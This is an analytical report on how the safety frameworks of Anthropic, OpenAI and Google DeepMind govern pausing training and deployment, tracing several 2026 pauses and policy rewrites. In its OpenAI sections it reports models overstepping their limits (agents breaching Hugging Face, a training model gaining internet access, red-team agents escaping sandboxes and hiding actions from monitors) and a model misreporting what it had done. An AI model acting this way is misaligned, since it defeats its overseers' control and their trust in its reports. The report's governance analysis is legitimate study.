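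Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but wrote in his own name, offers the fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had warned from the start that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

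The defence is accurate for the versions from October 2024 onwards, which include a footnote about less careful competitors, but it is generous to version 1.0. Anthropic did not claim in February 2026 that a competitor's recklessness had forced it to change the policy. It said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was using its general power to amend the policy.

Anthropic also did much to create the impression that Karnofsky describes. In the changelog for version 2.0, it wrote of "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but left out the new footnote. People who read the changelog and not the footnotes had good reason to think the promise was firm, and some may have taken jobs because of it. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for one responsible practice or another.

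In a list of grievances that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, charges that version 3 abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied by listing costly choices that Anthropic had made anyway, including aggressive filtering of biological content, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

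Amodei's list is evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but Calvin was complaining about what it has bound itself to do. A company with a good record can still be free to change course next month. Anthropic hopes its staff will feel pressure from the Roadmap to finish safeguards on time, as they did under the old pause rule, but missing a public goal hurts the company much less than stopping a training run.

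The best argument for the rewrite is that it is more honest. If Anthropic would not have stopped alone while its competitors went on, the old wording falsely reassured the public. Version 3.0 also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if it considers its own contribution small. Version 2.2 included a duty of candour only in a footnote.

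Anthropic kept to the terms of a policy it was always entitled to change. But it withdrew the assurance that had made the policy worth relying on, before that assurance had ever required it to pause. The critics are right about that, even if they overstate how firm the text had been since 2024.

### The pretraining delay of November 2026

Anthropic's position under Appendix A became a practical question on 10 November 2026, when the company declared in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold for automated research. Zinner quotes Anthropic as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in a document released with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the definition of the threshold covers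 acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR calculated from the unredacted report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. The public cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development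 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up could help others go faster, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay is meant to strengthen security and improve alignment. Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

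Anthropic has raised the standards it must meet before it trains its next generation of models, and it is using the time to work towards them. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its training data and, before using major new algorithms in training, checking whether they are safe and whether it can monitor them.

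The delay covers pretraining. Anthropic continued to sell its existing models. It separately announced that it would wait 14 days before using new frontier models for capabilities research and would hold back some newer models from general release.

The policy does not appear to have required the delay. Amodei presents Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and the dates also suggest that the delay was voluntary. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* found the delay in the original prospectus of 26 October, where Anthropic wrote that it had "recently" postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The prospectus was dated two weeks before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

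The declaration would not have been enough to require a delay either. If the expected models are imminent, it satisfies the first half of the leading-company scenario, but Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That is hard to claim unless "soon" means within weeks, since Amodei has said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The other scenario would require strong evidence that every competitor at that level can contain the risk, yet Amodei has been arguing for legislation on the ground that one company's failure could endanger the public. Version 3.1 therefore left the delay to Anthropic's discretion.

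The delay supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic will sometimes slow down without having to, and it goes further than any known training delay under Anthropic's stricter policies before 2026. But Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The objection is fair, although Tech Trenches also acknowledges that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did delay something. The embedded evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could in principle confirm the dates.

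The condition for ending the delay is weaker than the evidence for the delay. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Version 2.2 tied the restart of pretraining to a set security standard, but now Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory progress, and nothing in version 3.4 requires it to show anyone how it decided before training begins.

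## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: the High and Critical rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the lower threshold, OpenAI must hold back its release until the company has dealt with the risk. OpenAI commits to halting development only if a model reaches Critical. The latest published version, version 2, dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 but does not appear to have published it by 4 December.

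### The 2023 beta: scores before and after safeguards

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), took effect on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. It covered four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included self-copying and automated AI research. It defined four risk levels for each category.

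| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or a search engine |
| Medium | Make existing experts better at creating a known threat |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or help anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a threat |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, help anyone at all to create a known one, or complete the whole process through connected equipment without human help |

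Testers scored each model twice. The pre-mitigation score showed the worst the model could do without safeguards, including after fine-tuning for the misuse being tested. For the post-mitigation score, they ran the same tests with safeguards in place.

OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. If the pre-mitigation score, measured without safeguards, reached high, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to protect the model against theft. Work that made a model safer could continue even when other development had to stop.

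In the two-month case, the model would score high before safeguards because it can guide a person with a basic science education. The company would postpone the launch until its filters lowered the score to medium, or release the model only to trusted customers, which OpenAI counted as a possible safeguard. The larger training run could go ahead, since a high score did not bar development. The programmers might lose access, because OpenAI's suggested security measures included restricting a model to a short list of named people.

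The post-mitigation score was only as reliable as the testers' attempts to get round the safeguards. In version 2, OpenAI called this scoring method "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard.

### What each threshold requires in version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because it had made no practical use of them. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

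A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and appropriate security while OpenAI develops it. A Critical model must also have such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

The requirements at High vary between the three tracked categories. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before external deployment. For cybersecurity it needs the same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. For AI self-improvement, the table of requirements lists only security controls.

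The company in the two-month case would again have to postpone its launch, but its programmers could continue to use the model, because the biology rule requires filters only for external deployment. The larger run could start unless the company expected the new model to reach Critical. Version 2 also requires High-standard security controls during development. Without them the company would be in breach, but no clause specifies what it must stop until they are ready.

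OpenAI also changed what counts as Critical, and therefore which models can trigger a halt in development. Version 2 lowered the cybersecurity threshold from finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects", as the beta required, to doing so in many well-protected critical systems. It raised the biology threshold by removing the case of a model that helps anyone at all to create a known threat.

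OpenAI also removed two other grounds for a halt in version 2. Under the beta, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild was Critical. Version 2 moves this ability to a list of research categories, where OpenAI's planned response is to make it a tracked category. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm and often needed a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that society has to respond but denies that this lets OpenAI "off the hook". He points to the beta's Critical threshold for persuasion, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. Under the beta, OpenAI would have had to stop developing such a model.

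A model meets the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The second test has an unusual weakness in that OpenAI would halt only after months of the acceleration it was worried about.

### The halt until a Critical standard exists

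Version 2's strongest wording is in its table of thresholds. If a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of the three tracked categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

Read literally, the word "specified" means OpenAI could end this halt by writing the standard, before it had built anything that met it. The general rule on Critical models mostly prevents this, because it requires adequate safeguards during development. Under the two provisions together, OpenAI must stop until it knows what protection a Critical model needs, and may then develop the model only with that protection in place.

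Version 2 has no Critical standard, and its appendix of example safeguards covers only High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) placed the company's Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework and described the safeguards OpenAI thought necessary.

OpenAI also left the scope of the halt unclear. It did not define "development", and it dropped the beta's exception for work that makes a model safer. Read strictly, the table would halt even training that might make a dangerous model safer, which OpenAI is very unlikely to have intended. The column heading adds to the doubt by labeling these entries "guidelines".

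A halt to development also depends on tests during development, and version 2's testing commitments are weaker than the beta's. In the 2023 beta, OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. It now runs its automated tests before deployment, and tests a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. If the forecast is wrong, OpenAI could develop a Critical model for some time without knowing it.

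### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

For each deployment, OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm. It then chooses safeguards for each, decides how to measure whether they work, and sets the result they must achieve. It records all this in a Safeguards Report, with an assessment of the remaining risk and any notable limitations of the evidence.

The harm could come from a malicious user or from a misaligned model acting on its own. To show that it has guarded against malicious users, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitors would catch misuse before the harm became unacceptable, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model cannot cause the harm alone, that its values or its obedience to instructions can be relied on, that human and AI overseers would stop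 it, or that restricted permissions prevent it from acting. One good argument can be enough for each route to harm, so OpenAI can release a model with weak filters if it trusts every customer.

OpenAI does not say how small the remaining risk must be, or how confident it must be in the assessment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the website GreaterWrong, concludes that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because OpenAI must set a pass mark for each safeguard. But it chooses the mark itself for each deployment, and version 2 does not require it to publish the figure. The beta required a medium score, which was crude but gave outsiders a fixed standard to hold OpenAI to.

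### Who recommends and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior OpenAI staff, reviews the evidence. For deployments, it can recommend going ahead, ask for further tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or narrower conditions of release. The group may also recommend other steps, but version 2 includes no procedure for advising a halt to training, and OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

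The chief executive has the final say, appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without consulting it. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. That is more than Anthropic's board could do under version 2.2, although work may have resumed by the time OpenAI's board intervenes.

Several checks in the beta are missing from version 2. In the beta, OpenAI promised to consult the board on appointments to the advisory group, have its Preparedness team send the board a monthly report, and let independent auditors check its evaluations. Under version 2, outsiders test a model when OpenAI considers it warranted and the testing is "available and feasible". When version 2 came out, Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who welcomed the update but accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". "Quietly" is fair for these changes and for the end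 of testing at each doubling of compute, because the change log mentions none of them, though it does disclose that OpenAI has made safety drills a lower priority.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, the team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### The clause on rivals

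Version 2 introduced a clause for the case where another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it must also meet three conditions:

- It assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
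- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI justifies the clause by arguing that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a rival's unfiltered model, filters on OpenAI's model stop fewer attacks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and repeats its conditions.

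The third condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal if a rival had none, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. If every developer had the same clause, standards could fall until they were just above those of the least careful company. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a "race to the bottom", but only the first condition sets a limit that doesn't depend on the rival, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

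A rival's release can also influence the decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge that part of the assessment publicly. OpenAI could therefore approve weaker safeguards because of a rival's model and describe this as an ordinary judgement that the safeguards were sufficient.

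OpenAI was more open about its clause than Anthropic was about its similar footnote of October 2024. The clause has its own section in the framework and an entry in the change log. It also requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, a condition Anthropic's footnote lacked.

By late 2026, OpenAI was proposing that rivals adopt common rules. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want every company to prove its safeguards are adequate before its models pass any agreed capability threshold. They argue that shared standards would spare cautious companies a competitive disadvantage, and cite OpenAI's own pause in training, which it began without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. They do not say how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

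### The six questions for version 2

| Question | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A judgement, based on tests and other evidence, that the model has reached the threshold | The same judgement; a forecast is enough to require extra safeguards during development |
| What does it stop? | External deployment, and for cybersecurity also large-scale internal deployment | Further development while no Critical standard exists, and afterwards any development without adequate safeguards |
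| Who decides? | The chief executive or a designated person; the board may reverse the decision | The same |
| When may work resume? | When safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of the deployment | When OpenAI has specified the standard and safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk during development |
| How firmly is it worded? | Firmly: models "must have" the safeguards | Firmly, though the order to halt is in a column of "guidelines" |
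| What exceptions does it allow? | The clause on rivals | The clause on rivals |

The firm wording matters less than it would if someone independent judged compliance, because the chief executive applies the framework and has the final say on changes to it, though the board can reverse those decisions. Unlike Anthropic's early policies, Version 2 does not require the company to publish changes before they take effect.

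### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, and that most of the document dated from 2023. The same day, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, but gave no date or text for a new halt rule.

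Version 2 therefore still seems to be in force. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to deal with new legal duties, it called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI was still using the old thresholds on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access that day to a model it rated Critical.

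Two other OpenAI publications suggest what a new version might contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. In it, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says it is working on a framework to codify the practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

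If OpenAI added these practices to the framework, the framework would include a checkpoint before staff could use a model for practical work, whatever kind of danger the model posed. In the two-month case, the programmers would have needed a favourable review before using the model. But OpenAI has not published the standard a model must meet to pass, and it says only that the advisory group "may" review the result.

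## OpenAI in 2026: the Critical rule reached for the first time

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical rule in August 2026, almost sixteen months after publishing version 2. Between July and September, it stopped or held back work six times. Version 2 clearly required one of these halts (the delayed release of OpenAI's Astra model) and arguably required three more. The other two were voluntary.

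| What OpenAI stopped or held back | When | Did version 2 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | For two weeks after an incident in July | No |
| Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | From 7 August | Arguably, and perhaps a wider halt |
| Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Arguably |
| The release of Astra | Until 3 September | Yes |
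| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Arguably, for models at Critical |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | Not for the reasons OpenAI gave |

### 7 August: "cannot rule out"

On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI tightened security around its more capable models and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent. It also paused any internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements, while other work on the model continued.

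OpenAI also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an official who said the company did so voluntarily, and suggests this may be the first time a frontier developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

The phrase "cannot rule out" does not appear in version 2, where OpenAI set different duties for different degrees of suspicion:

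- If automated tests indicate that a model "may possess or may be nearing" Critical capability, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper tests.
- If a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards without waiting for a formal finding.
- If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the model needs additional safeguards during development.
- If a model has reached Critical, the order to halt further development applies.

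A company can fail to rule out something it thinks unlikely, so OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out Critical capability might have required only more tests. Instead, OpenAI acted as if it had forecast that capability, adding safeguards and stopping the work that lacked them. But it did not act as if Astra had already reached Critical, and it described its measures as a way to let "further development of this model" happen safely.

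That is the most natural reading of the text, but a stricter one is possible. If OpenAI was in effect forecasting Critical capability, it needed adequate safeguards for all development of Astra, and it had not yet specified what a Critical model needed. On the stricter reading, all work on Astra should have stopped, including work that met the new requirements.

On the natural reading, the halt begins only when OpenAI formally finds that a model is Critical, and version 2 sets no deadline for that finding. OpenAI made the finding on 1 September, 25 days after announcing its suspicion. Anthropic's version 2.2 avoided this problem by treating a model as over the threshold when the company could not rule that out. OpenAI had good reason to adopt the same rule, because it regards its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

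### 18 August: the two-week pause and the hold on the largest run

In July, OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had slowed its research because of this breach and the finding about Astra. It said it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold.

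Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. She adds that the framework committed the company to pausing once a model reached Critical. The framework did contain that commitment, but on 18 August OpenAI still said that Astra "may" meet the threshold.

The two-week pause probably had a different cause. OpenAI gave no start date, but it later said that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and included some training for Astra. If the pause began soon after the incident, it began before OpenAI had its finding about Astra. Version 2 doesn't require a pause after an incident. If OpenAI has reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, it promises to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it can do both while training continues.

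OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and the company then took extra time over safety. Both can be true if the incident caused the pause and OpenAI used the time for improvements it already wanted. OpenAI didn't mention a duty under the framework in either explanation.

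The hold on the largest run is easier to connect to the Critical rule. According to OpenAI, the larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, which it almost certainly expected to be at least as capable as the current one. The duty to add safeguards during development therefore arguably applied to them. During the hold, OpenAI used smaller training runs and tests to study how its models behaved and to check its safeguards before going further.

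On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were also still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first. A literal halt would have stopped that work too.

On the same day, OpenAI described a much narrower halt rule. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This rule applies to single activities rather than a model's whole development, but unlike the Critical rule, it sets a deadline and requires staff to stop if they are still unsure when it passes.

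### 28 August to 3 September: resuming without a published standard

OpenAI restarted the large RL run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Four days later it classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

OpenAI had good evidence for the classification. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found and exploited previously unknown flaws.

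In the same announcement, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The order to halt until a Critical standard exists therefore never visibly took effect, because OpenAI already had safeguards it considered sufficient when it made the formal finding. OpenAI may have delayed the finding until it would no longer have consequences, or it may have needed several weeks for expert tests and prepared its safeguards in the meantime, much as Anthropic did before it released Claude Opus 4. The second explanation is more plausible, because OpenAI announced its suspicion the morning after forming it, which a company trying to hide a result would be unlikely to do. Version 2 would have allowed the delay in either case.

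The standard the safeguards had to meet is less clear. OpenAI set two aims for a model with Astra's cyber capabilities. Safeguards must robustly prevent malicious people from using it to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on such targets. They must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own, during development as well as after release. OpenAI gave no threshold for meeting either aim. Its new security requirements were more concrete, with stronger isolation of risky work, tighter limits on internet access and constant testing of the defences, but it did not present them as the "Critical standard" that version 2 calls for.

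OpenAI did publish a comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test of attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of trials when OpenAI's production safeguards were absent, and Astra never did.

Both results are clear improvements, but neither shows that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra still fails to refuse about one request in twelve, leaving those to other safeguards. The second test reproduces a failure OpenAI already knew about, and a model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only during the test.

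So OpenAI resumed work when it judged that it had met its own requirements, which it had written in the preceding weeks. If OpenAI had updated the framework before any model reached Critical, as it had expected to, outsiders could at least have compared Astra's safeguards with a standard written in advance.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first limiting its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Version 2 clearly required OpenAI to delay this release until the safeguards were ready.

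### The September pause

Less than three weeks later, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after an 11-day pause, which puts the start of the pause at 20 September.

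During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research systems. Some succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, improved its monitoring and its ability to shut work down, and resumed training with internet access blocked.

OpenAI reported only that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding it from OpenAI's monitors. An agent might still find a difficult route, or an easy one where the monitors would catch it. The result may well be a reasonable basis for restarting, but OpenAI set, ran and judged the test itself, and it did not announce the restart until 23 October.

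The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

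Whether version 2 required the September pause depends on which models the pause covered. Once OpenAI decided its containment was inadequate, the rule on Critical models barred it from training Astra or anything stronger. For models below Critical, version 2 required OpenAI only to review its safeguards after the escape.

According to InfoCom, OpenAI presents the pause as a safety decision that put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has not said that its framework required the pause. The disadvantage was no doubt real, but a company should not be credited with generosity for keeping a promise. If OpenAI considers such a halt optional even for Critical models, the "must have" in version 2 is a weaker commitment than it appears.

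### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model it had launched that month. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the explanation that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the newspaper. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI had praised the previous Astra for staying within its authorised scope, so a single update reversed one of the improvements on which the company had based the September release.

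Version 2 does not automatically bar such a model from release. These results undermined any argument for release based on the model's values or its obedience to instructions, but OpenAI could still have argued for release based on oversight or restricted permissions. The decision was therefore discretionary unless those arguments also failed, which OpenAI has not claimed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the decision to the normal course of business, saying that the model would not have been good for users. By November, OpenAI was citing the decision as a case of holding a model back to meet safety standards. The two accounts are compatible, since a dishonest agent is both a bad product and a safety problem, but they make the episode weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but commercially attractive.

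The company told the Journal that this was separate from the September training pause. It also kept the base model and hopes to put it through further RL training.

### Safety cases before training continues

Also on 28 September, OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in RL training. They require a team to make a satisfactory argument that a run is safe before it goes ahead, so a lack of evidence is enough to stop it. Under version 2, by contrast, training continues unless a model reaches a capability threshold or OpenAI forecasts that it will.

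*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account in Chinese by 卜, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI should also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

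The vetoes are a real change from version 2, which gives the Safety Advisory Group no power to block a decision. Mowshowitz welcomes them but would extend them to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management does not hold them all. He also objects that the guidelines do not treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident if something stops the model or it gives up. He does not think OpenAI would have a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system even if it followed every guideline.

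The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. They also mostly address models that misbehave, rather than people who misuse them. In the two-month case, the guidelines could delay the larger training run if it were an RL run with poor containment, but the lateness of the company's biological filters probably would not be a reason to delay it.

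By November OpenAI had partly put the guidelines into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central control system that OpenAI introduced for its research work on 9 November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. When OpenAI decides to stop a job, the system cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds, and if the system fails, no job can continue. This makes a halt much easier to carry out and harder for a single team to ignore. The quality of the safety cases still depends on the people who approve them.

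### The November stage reviews

On 18 November OpenAI extended the idea of a checkpoint from training to a model's whole life, with safety reviews between research, internal deployment and external deployment, and different protections at each stage. During research OpenAI cannot yet trust a model's alignment, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work that gives it broader access, so its alignment and the controls in the surrounding system matter more. OpenAI says it has extended monitoring to all internal deployments in which models use tools.

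A stage review stops a model by default until OpenAI makes a positive case for moving it to a new stage, whereas the Critical rule stops a model only after OpenAI has found it dangerous enough. A stage review would therefore have removed the difficulty over "cannot rule out" in August for any model waiting to move to a new stage. It would not have settled what to do about training already under way, which the September guidelines cover.

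The guidelines and stage reviews are not yet part of the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group must review changes to the framework and make a recommendation. OpenAI has published no such procedure for changing the guidelines or stage reviews, although they now do more than version 2 of the framework to determine when OpenAI's training stops.

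## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: putting work on hold

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. It said it would put work on hold or take other measures if a model came close to a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. The company weakened that sentence in version 2.0 and dropped it in version 3.0. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. It has firm rules on releasing models but almost none on stopping training.

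### From an early warning to a decision

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). To set one, it works out how a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes CCLs for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

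The company looks for these abilities with early warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, at a point where a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If that assessment is in four months, for example, the alert should go off while the model is still more than four months of ordinary progress from the CCL.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the CCL and writes a response plan. Most plans mainly apply safeguards. If the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply raise the alert threshold. That is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious, but it means an alert doesn't always lead to new safeguards.

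If the model reaches the CCL itself, the company assesses the risk that remains with safeguards in place and writes a safety case. An internal governance body must accept both before general release.

The timing of the tests limits what the process can stop. Version 3.1 clearly requires a full assessment only before a model's first external deployment, with an exception for small private releases. Google DeepMind also describes testing "as appropriate" during development, but the company could use a model internally for some time before it has to establish whether the model has reached a CCL.

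### The hold sentence in each version

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 covers the case where a model reaches the warning level before suitable safeguards are ready. The company then "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise early warning test.

The two options are very different, because a company that chooses a better test doesn't have to put anything on hold. Google DeepMind could choose either option, but the same sentence required that no model reach a CCL without appropriate security and that no model at a CCL be deployed without appropriate safeguards against misuse. A better test would meet these requirements only if it showed that the model was further from the CCL than the first test had suggested.

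"Would" is still weaker than "will", and Google DeepMind called the whole framework exploratory. But the hold would begin at the warning, before the company had built a dangerous model, which is an advantage over many later halt provisions.

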